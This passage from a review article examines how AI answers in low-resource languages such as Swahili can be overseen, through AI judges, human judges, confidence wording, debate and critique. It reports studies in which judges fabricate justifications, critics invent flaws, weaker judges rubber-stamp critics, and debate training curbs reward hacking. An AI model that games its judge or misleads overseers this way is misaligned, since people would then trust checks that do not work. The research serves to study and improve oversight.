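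Son and colleagues also measured how clearly each judge separates good answers from bad ones in 122 languages. The good answers were proper reading tests, and the bad ones mixed passages, questions and options from different tests. For each language, they divided the gap between the average scores for good and bad answers by the judge's largest gap in any language. The judge's consistency is the average of these ratios. If a judge's gap is 4 points in English and 2 in Swahili, its consistency over the two languages is (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75.

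The closed judges scored about 0.8 or higher, while the open judges and reward models mostly stayed below 0.6. In lower-resource languages, good answers tended to lose points and bad ones to gain them, so scores moved towards the middle. One open judge, Prometheus 2, gave a good test 5 out of 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, citing flaws that did not exist. It gave a scrambled test 1 in English but 5 in Amharic, and its explanation cited as a strength a link between passage and question that wasn't there, which would reassure someone who read only the explanation.

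Lucas and colleagues put the accuracy of reward models in low-resource languages at 49–50%, no better than guessing, and argue that this makes safety training after the initial training ineffective. Their paper gathers results from other studies and does not test reward models itself. The figure should not serve as a general estimate without details of the models, languages and answers behind it. Accuracy also varied considerably by model and subject in Son and colleagues' tests, so a single figure would be a poor guide to how accurate a particular reward model is in Swahili.

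The judges tested by Fu and Liu and by Son and colleagues all date from 2024 or earlier. The strongest models of late 2026 score far higher on exams in Swahili and may well judge Swahili answers better, but higher scores don't guarantee that a judge will detect harmful content after a warning. Anyone who wants to use a current model as a Swahili judge still needs to test it on Swahili answers.

### Checking a judge in each language

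Researchers often skip that test. Doğruöz and colleagues surveyed the ACL's archive up to November 2025 and found 650 papers on AI judges. Only 49 mentioned low-resource or multilingual work in their title or abstract, and 33 of those used AI models to evaluate answers or other text.

Of the 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, two checked only the judge's consistency, and eight did neither. Some of the 23 did not check the judge in the languages that mattered. Mendonca and colleagues, for example, built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Thakur and colleagues used an AI judge in 18 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, and treated its preferences as correct without checking them.

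The papers also relied heavily on GPT models as judges. Of the 33 papers, 26 used them and ten used no other judge. If GPT models share a weakness in Yoruba, several studies could reach the same wrong conclusion and seem to confirm one another.

Doğruöz and colleagues recommend checking an AI judge against human judgments in every language where it will be used, at least on a small sample. They also want researchers to say who the annotators were, report how uncertain the results are, and keep using older automatic measures alongside the AI judge where reference answers exist.

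If most answers in a small sample are good, it may contain too few bad ones to measure how often an AI judge catches them. In the Japanese test of the second model, annotators found only 30 unacceptable replies among the 400 they labelled. The AI judge caught 11 of them, or 37%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 54%. Narrowing that range to about 10 points either way would take around 90 unacceptable replies. If such replies were equally rare, annotators would have to label about 1,200 replies in total to find that many.

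A cheaper way to test an AI judge would be to plant errors in correct answers. A Swahili-speaking pharmacist could take 100 correct answers, change the dose or reverse a warning in each, and count how many of the altered answers the judge rejects. The judge should also grade the originals, because a judge that rejected every answer would otherwise get a perfect score. Planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own, so a judge that does well should also be tested on some real mistakes.

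## Human judges in low-resource languages

Checking an AI judge in Swahili requires people who can tell a right Swahili answer from a wrong one. They are hard to find because they must know both the language and the subject. For medical questions, for example, a native speaker may have no medical training, and a doctor may have learned medicine entirely in English.

### What a native speaker notices

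*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to sort patients' written messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, by urgency. A non-speaker produced the first set of phrases using English medical concepts and machine translation. A Kinyarwanda speaker found them grammatical but unlike anything a patient would say. They followed English syntax, sounded too clinical, and lacked the loanwords people use for things like malaria and sugar.

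The project had the phrases rewritten from scratch because reviewers tend to anchor on a fluent draft. They look for errors in it and think less about what a patient would actually say. For the Swahili version, Bayizere gave the writer English meanings and an empty column to fill. This is one project's experience rather than an experiment, but a nurse reading a fluent Swahili answer may likewise fix an odd word and overlook an assumption.

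The project also shows the limits of relying on one native speaker. Bayizere looked for a clinician to check the urgency labels but did not secure one. No second person labelled the data either, so inter-annotator kappa can't be calculated.

### Rwandan doctors as judges

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,609 medical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. Local clinicians and five AI models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2, answered them. Six bilingual doctors scored the answers to 524 questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, working in English for 416 questions and in Kinyarwanda for the other 108.

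The two best models averaged about 4.5 in English. The four models that could produce usable answers in Kinyarwanda scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English. The doctors scored every model above the local clinicians, whose shorter answers more often left out important information.

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) used the same scores to compare the doctors with five AI judges. The AI judges found no demographic bias in roughly 3,000 answers, while the doctors found some. A local judge may be better placed to notice this kind of problem.

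The doctors agreed only modestly with each other. Their average kappa was 0.32, compared with 0.53 for pairs of AI judges, although the doctors agreed slightly more than the AI judges on another measure. Two doctors scored each answer alone and then discussed any scores more than a point apart, so their final scores were not independent. Nobody recorded how the discussion changed the scores, so the study can't show how reliable a doctor would be working alone, as the nurse does.

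The doctors were also biased. Williams and colleagues estimate that the odds of a higher score were 2.65 times as high when a human had written the answer. This seems to conflict with the higher average scores for AI answers. Presumably the doctors marked human answers down less than the AI judges did, but still preferred the AI answers overall.

The study had no agreed set of right answers, so it could not measure the doctors' accuracy. Williams and colleagues concede that an AI judge may disagree with the doctors because it is closer to the truth. Clinical guidelines could settle some disputes, but many poorer countries lack comprehensive guidelines.

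When Rutunda and colleagues let clinicians choose which language to answer in, doctors preferred English, probably because they had trained in it, while nurses preferred Kinyarwanda. The person best qualified to check a dose may therefore not be the one most comfortable doing so in Kinyarwanda.

The same lack of a standard affects a test in education. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages mostly gave AI tutoring answers higher scores than GPT-5.2 did. The paper suggests that GPT-5.2 underrated the answers, but the native speakers may instead have been too generous.

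### How readers respond to confident wording

A judge who can't check an answer may rely on how certain it sounds. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tests whether this is safe in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin.

They first measured how often confident answers were wrong:

1. Online workers in each language wrote phrases expressing certainty and uncertainty.
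2. The researchers put the ten most common phrases, half of them certain, into example answers.
3. GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answered 7,494 exam questions in each language, three times over, and copied the style of the examples.
4. Three people per language rated GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong. Classifiers trained on their ratings did the same for Llama.

They then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, each with only the start of an AI answer, such as "I think it's…". They chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. The test left out Mandarin because the models produced too few weak phrases in it.

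The table shows the results for GPT-4o in percent. The last row multiplies the two rows above it.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers overall | 19.0 | 23.7 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
| Wrong answers among those with strong wording | 11.3 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| People who relied on strong wording | 66.3 | 54.5 | 61.9 | 78.9 |
| Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer | 7.5 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 11.7 |

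GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases were weak. The extra hedging gave Japanese readers little protection, because the bilingual participants relied more on Japanese phrases than on English ones at every strength, including the weak phrases.

The estimated risk is rough because it combines errors measured on exam questions with reliance measured on geography questions. Participants also never saw the answers, so they couldn't notice when one was wrong, whereas a nurse who reads "nine spoonfuls" can become suspicious even if the answer contains no hedge.

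The researchers also had to ask the models to say how confident they were, which models seldom do unprompted. An answer with no expression of confidence may begin "The answer is…", and people tend to rely on such plain statements even more than on emphatic ones.

### Internal, stated and perceived confidence

A phrase can mislead because the model chose it badly or because the reader interprets it differently from how the model uses it. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) examined both possibilities in Italian, Hindi and the five languages above.

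In a test of perceived confidence, ten people per language read 80 answers worded with varying certainty. For each answer, they gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to it. The average range was 39–61% in English, 34–60% in Japanese, 47–69% in Italian and 39–68% in Hindi. Italian and Hindi readers took the least certain phrases as more confident than most other readers did, while Japanese readers took the most certain phrases as less confident.

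The true differences may be larger. The researchers excluded anyone who gave a low probability to a phrase meant to sound certain, or a high one to a phrase meant to sound uncertain. This removes careless participants, but it could also remove people who read a hedge as politeness. The rule excluded three of the ten Hindi readers and none of the English ones.

The Japanese results don't contradict those of Rathi and colleagues, because a reader can think an AI system sounds unsure and still rely on it.

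For the model's side, the researchers tested 23 versions of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured confidence in four ways:

- the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option
- the share of ten repeated answers that were the same
- a percentage that the model stated
- the wording of the answer, converted to a probability with the help of the readers' ratings.

They then compared confidence with accuracy by sorting answers into groups of similar confidence:

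calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model is 90% confident in 60 answers and gets 42 of them right, which is 70%. It is 50% confident in another 40 and gets 20 right. The error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

On multiple-choice questions, the internal probability had the lowest error, followed by repeated answers, wording, and stated percentages. So a model can have a fairly good internal signal of its own uncertainty and still express it badly. In a smaller test with free-form answers, which are closer to what the nurse reads, wording had an error of 0.49 and the internal probability 0.54, so neither would be much use to her.

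Calibration was best in English, significantly better than in every language except French. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Larger models in the study tended to be better calibrated, but the researchers did not test the strongest models of late 2026.

### What this suggests about Swahili

Both studies cover only languages they classify as high-resource, largely because online workers who speak them are easier to find. Hindi is the closest to an exception, since it is medium-resource by its share of Common Crawl.

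These results show that findings from English readers can't be assumed to hold for readers of other languages. But they don't show whether Swahili readers are more like Japanese readers or German ones, so even the direction of the difference is unknown.

The effect of lower accuracy is easier to predict. Llama 3.1 8B got 77% of the German questions wrong, and it was wrong just as often when it used strong wording. If a model is less accurate in Swahili and doesn't hedge more, its confident answers will be wrong more often. An experiment with Swahili-speaking nurses would be needed to find out whether they would then rely on it less.

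### Fluent mistakes

A nurse who gets an answer in broken Swahili can at least tell that something may be wrong with it. As models become more fluent, she loses that warning, even if their factual accuracy improves less than their fluency.

The direct evidence that fluent errors mislead readers more than awkward ones do comes from translation. In a pilot study, *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018), awkward language reduced users' trust more than wrong meaning did. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 306 readers rated versions of a text with the original beside them. They rated faithful versions higher than easier but less faithful ones when the text was simple, but there was no reliable difference when it was complex. Both studies measured trust or ratings, so they don't show how many wrong answers a nurse would accept because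 they were fluently worded.

### Acting on AI advice

Studies of health workers suggest some reasons for concern about human judges. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) recounts research by Okolo and colleagues with community health workers in India, who often treated AI output as infallible. That research predates chatbots based on language models. In a follow-up study, even simple visual explanations of an AI system's predictions were widely misread, which is a reason for caution about methods that try to help a judge by showing more information.

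More recent evidence comes from clinicians who used an AI system in African primary care. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports that in 118 patient encounters (8% of the total), a risk in the clinician's original notes was fully resolved after the AI system gave advice. But clinicians adopted harmful and beneficial advice at different rates, and the study calls for trials to test whether patients benefit.

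Neither result shows how often health workers accept wrong answers or reject right ones in a low-resource language, the two figures that matter most for oversight. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to study AI support for community health workers in Rwanda. Field studies there were under way in early 2026.

### The supply of judges

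In *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, Marivate (2026) argues that developers can produce models for new languages much faster than anyone can find qualified people to check them. A major benchmark covers 64 of Africa's 2,144 languages. Judges of open-ended answers must be literate in the language and able to assess facts, safety and cultural fit.

Judges who speak a low-resource language fluently may still struggle with a long written debate in it. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) had only three evaluators per language, who judged 50 sentences. The evaluators for Fongbe, a language of Benin, rated their own reading at 3 out of 5 and their writing at 2, since few people learn to write it at school.

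Recruiting online would only partly help. Marivate warns that it can favour people abroad or with good internet access over those the models will affect most. Even for Mandarin, Rathi and colleagues had to add a handwriting test because so many bots signed up.

Qualified judges are also expensive. The Rwandan doctors earned about $9.17 for each answer they scored. At that rate, the roughly 1,200 labels needed to measure how well an AI judge catches rare bad replies would cost about $11,000 per language. A developer could afford that, but not the cost of checking every answer. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that if each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers asked one question per working day, checking the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the doctors' fee.

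Claude Opus 4.1 scored a Kinyarwanda answer for about 12 cents. It was the AI judge closest to the doctors, but its scores were equivalent to theirs on only four of the 11 criteria.

Marivate describes how to use scarce judges more efficiently by giving them the test items that best distinguish good models from bad ones. But finding those items requires an initial set of human labels, which the least-resourced languages may not have.

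### Who sets the rules

A native-speaking judge may also have to apply instructions that someone else wrote. If those instructions have no category for advice that confuses two local brands of syrup, the judge's knowledge of the brands may never affect the result.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. They asked who designed each evaluation, including the choice of harms, tasks and measures, and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and access to models. They then assessed whether the African participants could choose what to test, run and repeat the tests, publish, and continue without anyone's approval.

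| Who designed it | Who controlled the resources | Projects | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, or shared | Outsiders | 4 | None or minimal in two, not assessed in two |
| African team | Outsiders | 3 | Partial |
| African team | Shared | 1 | Partial |
| African team | African team | 2 | High |
| African team | None used | 2 | Only for critique or analysis |

As Adan and colleagues acknowledge, the link between resources and independence is partly true by definition, because they count being able to run the tests as part of independence. In these cases, control over design alone never led to more than partial independence. With so few projects, this is a pattern in the documents, not a statistical result.

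Kenya took part in two international exercises in which another institute ran the tests and set the method for judging the results. In the first, which covered ten languages, Kenya's institute labelled and analysed the Swahili replies, while Singapore's ran the models, wrote the labelling guide and led the analysis. In a later exercise on AI agents, Kenya contributed new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the lead institute ran them and supplied the scoring method.

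The reasons for this division are unclear. Canada, a much richer country, also had no documented role in running the models, so money doesn't fully explain it. Public documents don't show whether either country wanted to do more.

In the exercise on agents, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Yet the AI judge and the annotators had seldom disagreed in Swahili in the ten-language exercise, so good agreement on one kind of task evidently doesn't guarantee it on another. The people best able to notice the problem in Swahili had little control over the scoring.

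Adan and colleagues recommend that each participating institute get direct access to the models and lead the work on at least one category of harm, including how it is scored. A Kenyan institute could then add a test for wrong drug doses, have local pharmacists write the scoring rules, and rerun the test whenever a new model comes out. Kenya currently has no documented right to rerun even the tests it helped build.

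## When debate and critique help a weaker judge

Few people know both Swahili and medicine, so the nurse will often have to judge an answer without their help. Debate and critique should make up for some of the missing expertise. In English-language experiments, they helped some judges, but others gained nothing, and a few became less accurate after reading a debate.

### From hidden texts to visible ones

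In several early experiments, the debaters could read and quote from a short story that the judge could not see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that such debates helped both people and weaker AI models choose the right answer. The advantage shrank when judges could read the story themselves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that this suggests debaters helped partly by finding the right passage, and less by making the judge better at checking.

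The comparison with consultancy also made debate look better than it should have. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in some of this work believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If half the consultants argue for the wrong answer, that judge will be right only half the time.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues added maths, coding and logic tasks in which no text was hidden from the judge. Debate still beat consultancy when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer, but results were mixed when debate was compared with a judge answering the question alone.

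A group at New York University tried to create a wider gap by asking people who couldn't program to judge arguments about code. It dropped the design after two pilots with five judges each. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus argued badly for wrong answers. One consultant, for example, claimed that 14 is less than 5. Judges often saw through a consultant without help from an opponent, so the design couldn't show the value of debate.

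### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues dropped the assigned positions. Their version of debate works as follows:

1. A proposer writes an answer to a problem.
2. A critic, which is a second copy of the same model, reads the answer, decides whether it agrees, and gives its reasons.
3. Both argue for two rounds. In each round they write at the same time, so neither sees the other's new argument.
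4. A weaker model from the same developer decides whether the proposer's answer is right.

The main comparison is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same answer without a critic. In two shorter versions, the judge sees either the answer alone or the answer and the critic's first statement.

The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A correct program had to pass a set of hidden tests, and a correct puzzle answer had to match a hidden grid exactly. The judge could see the whole problem for both kinds of task. Every debater could solve more problems than its judge. The gap was widest for Gemini, with the debater solving 63% of the puzzles and the judge 13%.

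The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1. For each kind of answer, right or wrong,

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers. For the first, a hit is a right answer that the judge accepts, a false alarm is a wrong answer that it accepts, and a miss is a right answer that it rejects. For the second, a hit is a wrong answer that the judge rejects, a false alarm is a right answer that it rejects, and a miss is a wrong answer that it accepts. If 60.8% of the answers are right and the judge accepts every answer, its accuracy is 60.8%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.38, the average of 0.76 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

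The table shows macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
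| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

Full debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on the first three pairings and made no detectable difference on the last two. The experiment could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points on those two pairings.

The reported range of gains is 7 to 16 points because the result for the first pairing depended on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example. The judge sometimes responded by inventing counterexamples with arithmetic mistakes and rejecting correct answers. Simpler instructions raised its score with consultancy by 8 points, which cut the gain from debate to 7.3.

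The stronger judge also gained less from debate. On the same code debates, the 122B model scored 80.5 with consultancy and 83.7 with debate. One critique raised the smaller 35B judge's score to 84.6, about the same as the 122B judge's score with debate.

Critiques mostly helped judges reject wrong answers. The Qwen judge accepted wrong answers 35 percentage points less often with a critique than with the answer alone, and the Gemini judge 21 points less often. Opus 4.5 was different because it rejected too many right answers without one. With a critique, it accepted right answers 33 points more often and wrong answers about 9 points more often.

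More argument on the proposer's side did not have the same effect. When Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant who solved the code problems independently, the 35B judge did not improve detectably and the 4B judge got worse.

### The usable advantage

To explain why three pairings benefited and two did not, Elasky and colleagues propose that the critic must offer a usable advantage. This has two parts:

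- The critic classifies answers as right or wrong better than the judge does from the answer alone.
- The judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

The first part can fail even when the critic is good at finding mistakes. The gpt-oss critic scored slightly below its judge as a classifier, and the smaller Qwen critic scored only 0.7 points above its judge, so neither could help much. This happened even though the debater model in all five pairings was better at checking answers than at producing them, which is one reason to expect a critic to help.

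The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, and recorded whether it had worked anything out for itself. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases with consultancy, 31% with full debate and 16% with one critique. For the 4B judge, the figures were 67%, 53% and 25%. The three judges that benefited did so in at least 88% of cases in all three formats.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes one example of each outcome. In the first, the program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's program declared the task impossible only if *s* was smaller than *n*. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the sum is always at least 2*n* − 1, so *n* = 3 and *s* = 3 is impossible because the smallest sum is 5. The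 judge worked through that case and rejected the program.

In the second example, the program failed when *n* was 0, and the critic pointed this out. The gpt-oss judge drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for *n* = 0, though the program had no such rule, and confidently dismissed the objection. The critic had identified the exact case to check, as a critic might point the nurse to a line of the leaflet, but the judge didn't check that case in the program.

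It is less clear how much the successful judges really checked. When they could see the critic, their macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's own, which would also happen if they simply copied its verdict. A June 2026 update of *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that, for the larger Qwen pairing, the judges' recall (the share of cases they identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Critics make more mistakes on hard problems, which explains some of the drop. Even so, the researchers concede that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping". Judges can appear to check and still adopt the critic's verdict, so the evidence is better for the first part of the condition than for the second.

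Both parts also failed in each of the two unsuccessful pairings, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one is missing. The three successful pairings were the most capable ones, which could explain their success instead. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are few, and that the usable advantage is a hypothesis that fits their data, not an established law. They suggest testing both parts on a small set of labelled answers before relying on a critic.

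### Why one critique was usually enough

In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. In the unsuccessful pairings, further argument didn't help either. For a single verdict, it may therefore be enough to show the judge an answer and one independent critique. This costs less to run than a debate and gives a human judge less to read.

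The June update added three pairings on competition maths. Debate beat consultancy on two of them, bringing its total to five of eight pairings. One of these gains came with the gpt-oss judge, which scored 68.2 with consultancy and 74.6 with debate, but 75.0 when it saw only the answer. The consultant had misled the judge, and adding a critic only corrected for that.

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised two objections in a comment on the update. One was that macro-F1 could favour debate because it penalises judges who accept nearly everything, as they tend to do in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with measures that avoid this problem, and all five gains remained significant.

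The other objection was that the method is an elaborate form of grading rather than a test of debate, because the critic is allowed to agree. The paper concedes that the method is not adversarial. An honest critic is a realistic aid for a nurse using today's systems, but the results provide little evidence about a critic that is trying to deceive her.

### People who read debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debates in which one side always defends a falsehood. They recruited 507 people online, all with English as their first language, so the results don't show how well a Swahili speaker would judge debates in English or Swahili.

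The researchers chose ten little-known topics in science and technology and wrote ten pairs of statements about each topic, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One topic was supersonic passenger aircraft. A person who believes that such aircraft never existed will probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. About half the participants began with the right general belief about their topic and half with the wrong one.

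Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. Some participants discussed the question with other people or with two AI models after giving their second answer. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| What participants did | Before | After |
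|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Read a debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| Read a debate before a discussion with people | 52.0 | 63.0 |
| Read a debate before a discussion with AI models | 50.5 | 54.3 |

Only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant, and it probably overstates the benefit. With two options, those participants began below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that only made them unsure would have raised their score to about 50%. Two other groups also read a debate and then answered the same question again. The average for all three groups rose from 48% to 58%, which is a smaller gain but still encouraging, because all three groups improved and the consultancy group did not.

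Participants who had read a debate were right 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, so their confidence was a useful signal of accuracy. Consultancy, by contrast, made people more confident without making them more accurate. The same could happen to a nurse who asks a chatbot whether it is sure.

### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also combined the judgments of several people by sorting the existing answers into groups and counting votes. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result in the human experiments.

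Suppose three nurses have read a debate about the syrup. Two of the nurses favour three doses a day, with confidence of 40 and 35, and the third favours two doses, with confidence of 90. Three doses wins by simple majority, but weighting the votes by confidence makes two doses win by 90 to 75.

Voting works by amplifying whatever tendency the judges already have. If each of three judges is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

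*p*²(3 − 2*p*).

This gives 65% when *p* is 60%, but 35% when *p* is 40%. Judges who make the same mistakes gain less than the formula predicts, because it assumes their errors are independent.

Most of the 20-point rise in the experiment came from the debate, not the voting. In the same data, individuals were right 61% of the time after a debate. A simple majority vote added about 1 point to that, and a weighted vote added about 4.

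Groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, but their accuracy did not improve (63.0% before, 62.2% after). Discussion with two AI models, each assigned to one of the statements, raised accuracy from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. A clinic with several nurses might do just as well by collecting their separate answers, which is also quicker.

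### AI models that read the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to eight AI judges. The table shows the percentage accuracy of six of them when the researchers had not told the judges beforehand what to believe.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 | 91 |
| GPT-4o | 86 | 85 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 79 |
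| Gemma 3 4B | 72 | 48 |

Only the rise in accuracy for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were significant. The two other small open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, also lost accuracy, but not significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with consultancy (77%) than with debate (84%).

These judges already knew most of the answers, so the researchers tried to recreate the human situation by instructing half of each model's judges to hold the correct general belief and half the wrong one. Accuracy before the debate then fell to about 50%. Debate raised it from 50% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 54% to 61% for GPT-4o, but barely changed it for the other three large models. Instructed beliefs differ from real ones, however, because the prompt told the models both to answer from a certain perspective and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. A model that stuck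 to the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

The study's title is too sweeping, since three of the five large models improved significantly under one condition or the other. The AI judges given no instructions were mostly more accurate than the people, both before and after the debate.

Groups of AI judges gained little from voting. The accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, which was not a significant change. When the copies had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of three that could disagree, the only copy with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while the only copy with the wrong answer gave it up just 18% of the time.

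Panels of seven judges drawn from different models did better, improving from 58% to 64% during discussion. These judges also had different personas, so it's unclear whether the mix of models or the mix of personas was responsible.

### Why the two studies disagree about AI judges

Elasky and colleagues found large gains for three of five AI judges, while Carro and colleagues found mostly small changes and some losses. The results differ partly because the judges had different amounts to learn. On its own, Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 13% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but it already got 93% of the facts right in Carro and colleagues' study. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief.

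The critics' freedom to agree probably matters as well. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, the critic's verdict is useful information, and even a judge that just copies it will improve if the critic is the better classifier. When debaters are assigned sides, each statement always has one copy of the model arguing for it, so the judge learns nothing from which side a debater takes and has to weigh the arguments, which is much harder.

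The claims also differ in how easily a judge can check them. An AI judge can trace a program with *n* = 3, but it can't look up American aviation policy in the middle of a debate. If it doesn't remember the facts, it can only go by how convincing the two sides sound. The nurse can check what the leaflet allows, but probably not what a clinical trial found.

Another possible explanation is that debate works best when the capability gap between judge and debaters is moderate. Carro and colleagues, who note that Kenton and colleagues saw signs of this in 2024, suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Opus 4.5 to benefit, and the small open models too weak. The other study doesn't fit this explanation well, because Opus 4.5 gained almost 16 points from debates by Opus 4.6, a closely related model. Nobody has yet run the same judges on both kinds of task, which would be the simplest way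 to tell these explanations apart.

### Critiques for human reviewers

Elasky and colleagues cite work in which critiques by AI models helped human reviewers find flaws in summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and computer code (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). In both cases, the critics sometimes reported problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticise.

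More recent models can outperform human reviewers overall and still make more false criticisms. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from the Nature family of journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, against 48.2% for the best human review, but its individual criticisms were less often correct. AI reviews also overlapped with each other much more than human reviews, so a second AI critic may add less than a second person would.

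It can be hard for a reader to tell when a critic has invented a fault. In tests for *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), AI reviewers received only the text of scientific papers, but some made specific, confident criticisms of the figures. A reader who assumed the reviewer had seen the figures would have no reason to doubt those criticisms.

Even honest help can work mainly when the AI system is already right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to 122 low-confidence questions. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's own answer was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Participants who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern, but where the model was right, they scored about 8 points lower than people who had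 no help.

A false criticism takes the nurse time to check, and if she doesn't check it, she may reject a correct dose. False criticisms can also discredit true ones. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, observed critics that raised several supposed flaws, withdrew each of them, and then found a real one. The withdrawn claims made the AI judge more likely to dismiss the real flaw.

### Training with debate

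All the experiments described so far used debate to improve a verdict. Debate was originally proposed for use in training, and the first results from training were limited to the hidden-text setting. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), researchers trained a model to debate copies of itself about short stories that the judge could see only in quotations. As the debaters became better at winning, the judge became more accurate.

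In 2026, Arcadia Alignment looked for a way to predict the effects of training with less compute. Instead of changing the model, its researchers imitated the pressure of training by generating 50 answers to each question and picking the ones that a weak AI judge rated highest. On programming problems, this selection made answers more convincing to the judge but less often correct. Adding a critic reversed the effect. Selecting the most persuasive critiques as well made almost no further difference. An extra round of rebuttals lowered accuracy on formal proofs. The main experiments covered only 28 questions.

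Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, carried out the training itself. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores from the judge without doing the task well. The setup was as follows:

1. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solves a competition maths problem.
2. The same model, acting as critic, argues that the solution is wrong.
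3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. With six votes out of eight, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

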